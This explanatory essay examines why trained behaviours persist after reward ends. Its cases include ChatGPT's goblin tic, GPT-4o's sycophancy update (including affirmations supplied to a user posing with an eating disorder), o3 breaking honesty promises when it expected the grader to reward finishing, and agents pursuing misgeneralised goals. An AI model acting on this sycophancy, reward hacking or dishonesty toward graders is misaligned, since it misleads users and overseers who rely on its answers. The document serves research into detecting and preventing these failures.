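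They attribute the spread to a model's default persona, which influences its behaviour under every system prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the default too, so the habit spreads to other prompts. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Across 120 models trained on the goblin habit or one of three other behaviours, habits generally spread less when the training prompt moved this activity further.

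This conflicts less with what happened in ChatGPT than it may seem. ChatGPT's goblin mentions were also heavily concentrated in Nerdy, the playful persona that had earned the reward. The other 97.5% of responses mentioned goblins at a low rate, but there were so many of them that they accounted for a third of all mentions.

Earlier training can also make a later habit spread further. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) under a particular persona. The gap in sycophancy between that persona and other settings averaged 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 points without the goblin training. These models learned from examples, whereas the Nerdy personality was trained with reward, so the results support OpenAI's explanation but don't test it directly.

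### GPT-5.5 and reused answers

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. Retiring a system prompt removes what triggered the behaviour, but it doesn't by itself change what the model has learned. The next model, GPT-5.5, launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. In Futurism's *Creature Feature*, one user reports that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, referred to a bug fix with the phrase "goblin with a flashlight".

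OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It later searched the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then writes more answers with goblins, some of which become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them strengthens the habit.

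Imitation alone shouldn't make goblins more common if the examples are a fair sample of the model's ordinary answers, because the model would reproduce its current rate. But it could make them more common if developers mixed in answers from the Nerdy setting and left out the Nerdy prompt. For example, if 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of ordinary answers mention goblins, and 2.5% of the examples come from Nerdy, then about 0.35% of the examples mention goblins. A model that imitates them will mention goblins more than three times as often as before in ordinary conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether it mixed the answers this way.

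Encouragement can therefore persist in saved answers, as well as in the reward model and the policy. Removing a reward doesn't remove the answers it has already shaped, and a later model can learn from them without ever receiving the reward. GPT-5.5 is an imperfect example. Its training began before OpenAI traced the problem, so it may still have included the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI doesn't separate the reward's influence from that of the saved answers.

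OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI published a command that removes this instruction, for anyone who wanted "to let the creatures run free". The instruction was meant to keep goblins out of the answers, but the model still had the underlying habit.

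### Looking for goblins from outside

The habit was hard to reproduce with simple questions. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking GPT models several short questions, ten times each, shortly before OpenAI published its explanation. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It didn't mention goblins in any of ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The piece took this as evidence against the idea that feedback training had caused the goblins, but later added a link to OpenAI's report and conceded the point.

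Other evidence in the same discussion suggests that the setting mattered. Arena, which compares chatbots and had no instruction against mentioning creatures, confirmed the pattern in its own traffic. One reader had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and then told it they liked its mention of goblins. Goblins and tiny hats appeared "every other turn" in that conversation. A test that uses only short, serious questions could easily miss this habit.

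A habit set off by playful or technical conversation explains the known cases of goblin talk well enough, so they don't show that the model had acquired a terminal goal. The model's stated opinion of goblins was also a poor guide to how often it mentioned them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten when asked whether goblins were good or bad. With Codex's system prompt, which discouraged talk of goblins, it answered "good" all ten times.

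OpenAI used the Nerdy reward to encourage a style it wanted to keep in one personality. It did not intend the reward as temporary encouragement, like a teacher's praise for an intermediate step. The case therefore shows that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the setting where it earned the reward, not that it can outlast a reward that trainers planned to withdraw.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI's newer models still have the habit. GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 1 October 2026. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to that date. It found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer and reports no goblin counts for GPT-6. A low count would suggest that the fixes had worked, but it wouldn't show which had mattered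 more, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

### Approval as part of the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

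OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

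An extra reward can change which answer scores higher even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward is 7 for a candid answer and 5 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' approval is 5 and 8. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores 6.4 and the flattering one 5.9. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by 6.5 to 6. The order switches at 40%, so a developer could increase the weight of approval several times without seeing much change, then get a very different model from the next increase.

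OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment", and the evidence for it is weaker than in the goblin case. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI didn't report retraining with the full update minus the thumbs-up reward. It therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward and how much from combining the changes.

Independent experiments support one part of the explanation, that people reward flattery. Wu and colleagues describe three experiments with 2,405 people that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Advice that validated people's behaviour made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. Participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave this advice. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that answers matching a user's stated opinion often got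 higher ratings, and that training on such ratings could reduce truthfulness.

The same preference helped the update pass OpenAI's tests. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Automatic evaluations also generally looked good, but the launch checks included none for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. A test that measures approval can't show whether a model trained partly on approval has learned to flatter.

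### How OpenAI withdrew the update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

OpenAI replaced the flattering model instead of training it further without the thumbs-up reward. This was a sensible way to protect users, but it means the case provides no evidence about whether sycophancy persists after the reward for it ends. To test persistence, researchers would have to continue training a copy of the withdrawn model without that reward and see whether the flattery declined. They would also need to train a second copy with the reward, since further training might change the flattery for other reasons.

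The thumbs-up reward wasn't temporary encouragement either. A user who presses the button is judging an answer, usually without thinking about what the model needs to learn next. Unlike the people who trained virtual dogs, users have no reason to give less approval as the model improves. OpenAI trained the model partly to get this approval, and the model learned to get it in ways OpenAI didn't want.

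Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry, and that fully solving it would probably require larger changes to how developers train models. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launching models and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users remained attached to GPT-4o after the episode. TechRadar reported that after replacing it with GPT-5, OpenAI brought it back for a few months to placate them, then retired it permanently in February 2026.

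## Tests that tell a goal from a habit

Counting how often a model calls a tool or mentions goblins can't show whether the behaviour is a habit, a means to something else or a terminal goal.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a task in which a language model estimates a height and can measure it any number of times, though each measurement adds less than the one before. A high number of measurements could mean that the model is trying to get the answer right, or that it is stuck in a loop, repeating an output because it has just produced it.

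### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists who study animals use the outcome devaluation test to help tell a goal from a habit. They train an animal to do something for food, make that food worthless to it, and then let it repeat the behaviour without giving it any food. Suppose a dog comes home for liver biscuits. Its owner lets it eat biscuits until it refuses any more, then takes it to the far end of the field. If the dog used to come home for the biscuits, it now has little reason to hurry, so if it sets off as usual, something else is driving it.

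In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it, the first group pressed less than the control group.

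The rats got no food during the test because even a habit might fade once pressing the lever brought food they now disliked. The control group ruled out the possibility that an aversion to any food would make a rat press less, and Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have known which food the lever produced and considered what that food was now worth to them.

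*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates this kind of test with a food worth +1 during training and −1 afterwards. A learner that predicts the result of pressing would expect the food, value it at −1 and stop at once. A learner that has stored only a value of +1 for pressing would keep pressing, because nothing in the test has yet shown it that the food's value has changed.

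Psychologists usually call the behaviour a habit if it survives devaluation. That is reasonable for a rat pressing a lever, since rats presumably don't value lever-pressing for itself. But a dog for which getting home had become a terminal goal would also ignore the loss of the biscuit. Devaluation can show that a behaviour isn't a means to the devalued outcome, but telling a habit from a terminal goal takes another test.

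### Does more training produce a habit?

The standard finding in rodents is that a briefly trained animal responds to devaluation and an extensively trained one doesn't. Manusky, Green and colleagues found this in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a flavoured drink (*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, 2026). The last stage of training took two days for some mice and seven for the others. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one. The extensively trained mice pressed about equally often in both cases.

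In a second test, the mice got a drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock, so they did best by not pressing the lever. The overtrained mice pressed more and got fewer drinks. When the researchers inhibited a brain area that earlier work had linked to habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes.

Other animal studies fit this pattern less well. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still worked less for it if they drank some beforehand, though individual rats varied. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 2 or 8, so a failure to respond to devaluation may also mean that an animal has had too little training.

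The effect is much harder to find in people. A 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues reported that after three days of training, but not after one, people kept pressing keys for a snack they were tired of. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra training, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed every time (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018). Two other teams also failed to replicate Tricomi's result.

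Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many apparent habits in these experiments came from people who still wanted the reward. Someone who is full may press for a snack to eat later. To avoid this problem, the researchers had 107 participants earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both worth money, and then read that gold would now cost them money. People were no less sensitive to this change after three days of training than after one. Most cut back sharply on gold. Those who cut back less tended to rate gold as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the change.

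Habits may still form in people if the training is closer to daily life. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023), people searched for gold in a phone app whenever they liked, until they got a message that their warehouse was full for the day. After that, opening the app only cost them money. People who had used the app for ten days cut back less than those who had used it for three. But a separate score of how far each person adapted was nearly the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45), so the result depends on how one measures the change.

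People may also have habits that they override when they have time. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, taught people which keys to press in a maze, then swapped some of the keys. After 600 practice trials, people slipped back to the old keys more than after 200, but mainly in the first second and a half, after which they tended to correct themselves. By analogy, a language model might show a habit when it answers immediately and suppress it when it reasons first, so researchers should test it both ways.

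### When the behaviour and the objective come apart

The usual test for artificial agents changes the situation so that repeating what the agent did in training no longer achieves the real objective. The best-known version, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used a simple video game called CoinRun. In training, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

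Someone looking only at the agent's score could miss this failure. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it by accident in about 56%.

Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank considerably when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. A few training cases in which the objective appears without the feature that usually accompanies it can therefore make a large difference.

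Another of their experiments is closer to encouragement because it involves an intermediate step. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Even without encouragement, a learner can apparently pursue a means like an end if it never meets a case where the means is useless.

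It is less clear that these agents had terminal goals. An agent that runs to the right may have a habit that almost any screen sets off. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall.

The maze agent in the same paper had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent still found its way to that corner through unfamiliar mazes, which is harder to explain as a fixed habit of movement. But training on many mazes had taught it to find new routes, so a flexible habit could produce the same behaviour. The agent might also have been looking for cheese in the wrong place, as a hungry dog might go to where its bowl used to be. A test can rule out that explanation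 only if the agent knows that the cheese has moved.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can tell a language model about a change, or train it on documents that describe one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took the second approach with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In the coding tasks, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers trained some copies of the model on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. They trained other copies on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task.

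A version of the model from late in training broke its promise about 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its dishonesty in these tasks therefore wasn't just a habit, and it doesn't look like a terminal goal either. The model apparently broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward the result.

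The documents changed which behaviour earned the reward, not what the reward was worth, so this isn't quite a devaluation test. It also covers only one kind of task, and the model might act differently on others. Still, it is better evidence about a model's reasons than a count of broken promises would be.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to the coin. The researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and it learned to choose answers by position rather than correctness. A habit of choosing A would explain this as well as a goal would.

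A failed test can also mean that the model couldn't do what the new situation required. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore starts with ordinary tests of ability, then changes the layout of a grid without making the task harder. It also examines the model's internal activity for information about the goal. This could help where several motives would produce the same behaviour, though a model may contain information about a goal it doesn't pursue.

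*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent trained for the best average reward on a fixed set of situations can learn the wrong goal. It proposes training the agent to keep its worst expected regret low instead. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin has high regret on that level, so the level affects training even if it is rare. Current versions of the method help but don't always prevent the problem.

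### Does reward become the goal?

Researchers also disagree about whether a trained system comes to aim at reward itself. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, contrasts the views of Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and a writer known as gwern. Turner argues that reward usually isn't the target, while gwern argues that it is for a broad range of learning algorithms.

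Turner points out that in the common methods, reward arrives after the system has acted, and the algorithm uses it to strengthen whatever computations led to the action. If those computations were about coins, the system becomes more inclined to pursue coins. It would come to pursue reward only if it was already reasoning about reward and training strengthened that reasoning. Training also can't favour reward over something that always accompanies it. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the end of the level earned exactly as much as reaching the coin.

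Gwern replies that a simple training algorithm can produce a system that does its own learning and planning, and that may learn to work out what earns reward and pursue it. Other algorithms plan for reward explicitly. Language models also learn about reward and graders from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already be reasoning about both. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a system's main aim.

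The two views lead to different predictions about temporary encouragement. A model that aims at reward should drop an encouraged behaviour once it learns that the reward has ended, and resume it if it thinks the reward is back. If reward has only strengthened the computations behind the behaviour, the model may continue even when it knows the behaviour no longer brings reward. Those computations could be a simple habit or planning towards a goal, so Turner's view doesn't imply that encouragement gives the model a terminal goal.

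The o3 result fits the view that models can aim at reward, but the coin experiment shows that they don't have to. The two systems were very different, so each view may be right about some models. Testing a particular model is therefore more useful than arguing from the definition of reward.

### A model once praised for asking questions

Suppose developers praised a model for asking questions while it was learning to handle vague requests. They wanted it to ask "For how many people?" when someone said only "Book a table for Friday". The praise has since ended, but the model still asks a lot of questions, and its developers want to know why.

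Developers first need something to compare the model with. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend an identical copy that hasn't gone through the history under study, which here could be a copy from just before the praise. A second copy, given the same later training without the praise, would help separate the effect of praise from that of further practice. The developers then change the situation in several ways.

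| Change | If asking is a means to finish the task | If it is a habit | If it is a terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request already gives the answer | Doesn't ask | Often asks anyway | Asks anyway, or finds something else to ask |
| A file would answer every question in advance | Reads the file | Reads it as often as the unpraised copy | Tends to avoid it, even if the work suffers |
| The model can't ask in the chat, but can send a slow form | Sends the form only if it needs an answer | Seldom sends the form | Sends the form even if it needs no answer |

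Suppose both models ask a question in 90% of tasks when details are missing. When the request includes the details, the unpraised model asks in 4% of tasks and the praised one in 55%. This would suggest that the praised model doesn't ask only to get information it lacks, but the developers should first check that it can find the details in the request. Otherwise they may mistake poor reading for a habit, as some researchers may have done with people who misunderstood devaluation.

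The file tests whether the model creates chances to ask questions. Suppose the unpraised model opens it in 95% of tasks. If the praised model opens it in 93%, it asks when a request prompts it to but doesn't create chances to ask, which points to a habit. If it opens the file in only 50%, it may be avoiding the file to keep a reason to ask. The developers should then offer a file unrelated to its questions. If the model opens that one only half the time too, it is probably neglecting files in general.

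In a longer conversation, a model with this goal might suggest that the user leave the details for later, or choose a vaguely described task over a fully described one. The developers should look for this behaviour in settings the model did not encounter while it was being praised. Otherwise, the model may only have learned to ask instead of opening files, and the developers would mistake that habit for a plan.

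The model could also be asking questions to gain approval. The developers can check this by convincing it that raters now mark unnecessary questions down. If it stops asking them and stops avoiding the file, it was probably seeking approval. If it continues to arrange chances to ask, even though this hurts its work on the task and lowers its expected rating, a terminal goal becomes the better explanation.

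Even then, the model may be acting out a character it has read about. Schulz and Scheuber suggest also comparing it with a "told copy", the model from before the training with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy also starts avoiding files, the description alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and the developers can't conclude that praise gave the model a goal. If it doesn't, and a separate task shows that it can use such descriptions, the training did something that the description could not.

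## Feedback protocols and how well each avoids the problem

Developers can keep a model from learning to ask needless questions in several ways. Some methods change how the model interprets feedback, without changing how the teacher gives it. Others change what the teacher rewards or what the model reads during training.

### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues call their algorithm COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

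Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Here f is the person's feedback, α sets the size of the change, π(s,a) is the probability of the action just taken, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. In a softmax policy with one preference per action, the preference for the chosen action changes by α × f × (1 − p), where p is that action's probability.

In the dog example, staying in the field is worth 0, the flower-bed route 6 and the straight path 10. If the dog stays in the field on 80% of walks and takes the flower-bed route on the rest, its average is 1.2, so the flower-bed route has an advantage of +4.8. With α at 0.1, one comment raises the preference for that route by 0.1 × 4.8 × 0.8, or about 0.38. Later the dog takes the straight path on 80% of walks and the flower-bed route on 20%. Its average is then 9.2, the flower-bed route's advantage is −3.2, and each comment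 lowers the preference for it by about 0.26. The owner doesn't have to plan when to stop encouraging the flower-bed route, because her encouragement turns into criticism as the dog improves.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. The same holds if the teacher adds a fixed amount of encouragement to her feedback for every action in a situation, because this does not bias learning on average, but extra encouragement for one action does.

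MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- hiding from the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

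Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. One of the researchers was the trainer, and they report no other measurements, so this is more a demonstration than an experiment.

For the last behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. This resembles removing a teaching prompt, though the trainer removed the ball all at once. The +4 worked because COACH spread it over a long stretch of past actions. At the setting used in the experiment, an action from two minutes earlier would still get about 70% as much credit as the latest action. Spreading credit that far back could also strengthen whatever else the robot happened to be doing, much as Skinner thought food did with his pigeons.

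MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an older algorithm that Knox and Stone also use in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). TAMER learns to predict the feedback a person would give each action and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. The researchers used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. After they gave it one reward for staying, it drove off.

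The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the prediction. For example, if the robot predicted 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward, a reward of 1 might lower the prediction for staying to 5, below the prediction for driving forward. With COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action it follows. TAMER also failed to learn the two behaviours that the trainer had built up from parts.

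Which interpretation of fading praise works better depends on whether the teacher wants to keep the behaviour. If she tapers her praise for a finished skill, TAMER may unlearn the skill, while COACH won't. If she tapers her praise for an intermediate behaviour that she wants the learner to drop, TAMER's tendency to unlearn it is useful. COACH keeps the behaviour when her praise fades to silence, because it doesn't update without feedback. She has to criticise the behaviour once the learner can do better, as people tended to do when a virtual dog that already performed well took the detour.

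Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found another weakness in COACH, which is that it ignores the discount factor. This can lead it to a poor policy if the teacher's feedback isn't an advantage. In one of their examples, one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while another gives 10 immediately. The first route's total discounted reward is 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH prefers it whatever γ is. Their variant, E-COACH, gives later feedback less weight. They proved that it converges when the feedback consists of immediate rewards, simple right-or-wrong signals, or exact advantages. Praise for an effort that achieved nothing is none of these, so the proof doesn't cover it.

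COACH has no reward model in which old praise could persist. The main drawback of not having one is that the teacher has to be present whenever the learner is learning, and her comments can't be reused for a later policy. Nobody could comment on every response a language model writes in training. Group averaging instead computes the advantage from a stored scorer's scores, but any encouragement the scorer has learned remains in those scores.

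### Caring only about the next reward

Knox and Stone looked at the discount factor instead. With γ at 0, a learner compares only the immediate reward for each available action. A dog at the door expects a large reward for going in and none for stepping back, so it goes in. It never adds up the praise for a lap, so it has no reason to repeat a cycle just because the total is positive. It can still go in circles if the most praised action in each place leads around a loop, but that takes a more unusual pattern of praise.

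To test this, they asked online workers to train a simulated robot to find water in a 30-square maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The workers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. The software learned to predict their feedback, as TAMER does, then planned with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robots did worse as γ rose. Of the 42 reward models learned from the feedback, 35 contained a positive cycle, including half of the models from workers who had punished more than they rewarded.

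In a second test, Knox and Stone reused feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. All 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. As γ rose, the car collected more predicted praise and did worse at its task.

Short-sighted learning makes more work for the teacher, who has to show the learner what to do at every point. To measure what short-sighted learning gives up, Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the water sent the robot straight back to the start. The robot could then keep earning praise after it succeeded, and adding the same amount to every reward no longer changed the best policy. Robots with a γ of 0.99 now learned about as well as short-sighted ones.

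The long-sighted robots had also learned more about their destination. Of the 19 that had mastered the maze, 18 found the water from each of ten squares off the usual route. When an obstacle blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 robots at a γ of 0.9 and none at lower values. The long-sighted robots may have had more practice in some of those squares, which would account for part of the difference. This flexibility is valuable when the praise was for the right thing, but if the praise was for an intermediate step, a long-sighted learner might also find its way around an obstacle to reach that step.

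Long horizons worked only because the maze was small enough for the software to reconsider every square many times a second. When it updated mainly the squares near the robot, the median number of steps to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use.

A language model that receives one score per response already has much of this protection, but one that receives a bonus at each step of a long task doesn't. A short horizon doesn't remove old praise from the reward model in either case. A dog with a short horizon will still step into the flower beds if that step has the highest predicted praise.

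### Keeping encouragement out of the ratings

In the kitchen game with Sophie, people who had a separate button for motivation used the evaluation channel less for encouragement. Developers could apply this to rating forms by having raters score how good an answer would be for a user today and, separately, how far it improves on what the model used to do. Only the first score would train the reward model. Developers could turn the second into a bonus with an end date.

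This depends on raters keeping their two answers separate. In the earlier maths example, trial and error was worth 5, the direct method was worth 10, and early raters added 6 points of encouragement to trial and error. If all 6 points go into the second answer, the direct method keeps its lead of 5. If 2 of them go into the first answer instead, the lead falls to 3, and the direct method still ranks higher. The evidence comes from people teaching a cartoon robot, so applying it to written answers is an analogy.

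Raters might also learn to ignore progress. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments in which people learned the scoring rules of a simple game, then compared pairs of paths. In the largest, 39 people saw each path's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. People's choices moved clearly towards whichever number they saw, though nobody told them to use it. Developers seldom know the true reward, but for a maths problem they could at least show raters whether the final answer is correct.

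When the researchers taught people one of these standards, better agreement with it didn't always produce a better reward model. Teaching people to judge by regret improved the learned reward functions, while teaching them to judge by total reward made the reward functions worse. Teaching regret improved the reward functions even in a new game, where the training hadn't carried over to people's choices.

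Changing only the question is easier, but its effect is less predictable. In a game where tunnels sent a vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where each path ended. The only significant shift was towards regret, which a different question had failed to produce. Developers who add a line such as "ignore effort" to their guidelines should therefore check how it changes the ratings.

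Raters may also behave differently if they think they are teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach better norms to a system that would learn from them. Asking raters to judge a finished product might reduce this, but none of these experiments measured whether people gave credit for effort or improvement.

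If encouragement has already entered the data, developers can collect fresh comparisons and discard the early ones, which works much better than keeping the early ones and diluting them. In the maths example, 900 early comparisons and 100 late ones lead the reward model to rank trial and error first. Adding another 8,000 late comparisons would reverse the order, but the direct method would lead by only about 2.5 points instead of 5. Deleting the 900 early comparisons instead would restore the full lead, though a reward model fitted to the remaining 100 would be noisier.

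Discarding data can have serious drawbacks, as Wolf and colleagues found when they trained reward models only on the latest comparisons. Fresh ratings can also leave out the answers people would now prefer. If the model shows its working in every answer, raters comparing its current answers can't show that they would prefer a shorter one, so they need to see some answers without the working. Even after they do, the policy changes only with further training.

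### Bonuses that leave less to unlearn

Instead of praising a step, a teacher can praise the change in how close the work is to being finished. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a formula for judging a stretch of behaviour this way:

reward collected + V*(end) − V*(start).

V* is the best total reward available from a situation. If someone gives a draft report 4 out of 10 before a revision and 7 after it, the revision earns 3. If the model then spoils the draft and repairs it, it loses 3 and then regains 3, for a net reward of zero. By the theorem on potential-based shaping, a bonus of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the potential returns to zero at the end.

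People rarely manage this by hand, since they praise steps forward and go easy on steps back. If they scored drafts instead of revisions, a program could subtract each draft's score from the next. This requires more ratings and a consistent scale. If a rater's standard for a 7 rises as the model improves, the same problem returns in the scores. The guarantee also applies only to praise for progress through the task, not to praise for doing better than last month, which is policy-dependent.

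Another option is to give the bonus only when the attempt succeeds. The learner then can't collect bonuses without ever finishing, but it can still add unnecessary steps before it finishes. The dog with a limit of 21 steps could loop ten times before going in and collect every bonus, so the bonus also needs a cap. Kim and colleagues' model came to zoom on every attempt, even though only correct answers earned the extra reward.

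A bonus tied to success also gives little help early in training, when encouragement is most useful. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the other groups receive no bonus.

Developers can also fade a bonus on a schedule, as SPEAR does, and then check what remains. If the help is a hint in the text prompt, they can leave it out and see at once whether the model still solves the problem. But a bonus isn't part of the model's input, so an attempt with the bonus looks just like one without it. To test the effect of removing a bonus, developers have to keep training for a while without it and measure the behaviour as they go, ideally alongside a copy that never had the bonus.

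The tool experiments suggest that trainers can't predict whether an encouraged behaviour will last, since tool use persisted in ToolsRL but faded in Kim and colleagues' model. If the behaviour persists and isn't useful, a small penalty can help remove it, as a penalty on tool calls did for Zeng and colleagues. The extra training takes time, and too large a penalty could suppress the behaviour where it is useful.

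### Telling the model that a behaviour is for training only

Developers can also write the exception into the prompt. They might add "Show all your working, because this is practice" to every training problem and leave the line out after training. They would hope the model learns the maths in general but learns to show its working only when asked. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and they have used it mostly to keep unwanted traits out of a model.

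In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", and the researchers later removed it, the model almost never used Spanish. It still often used capitals, though it learned them less well than it did without the prompt.

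Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. A softmax policy shows why this could be true. When it is trained to imitate an example, its preference for the demonstrated action rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that action. If the model would write Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% with it, the prompt cuts 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05. By the same reasoning, if a line in the prompt already makes a model show its working almost every time, a bonus for showing it would change almost nothing.

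Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the explanation. They taught a small model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four settings. In one, a model trained on examples that praised users for correct solutions also came to agree with incorrect ones. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this sycophancy. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

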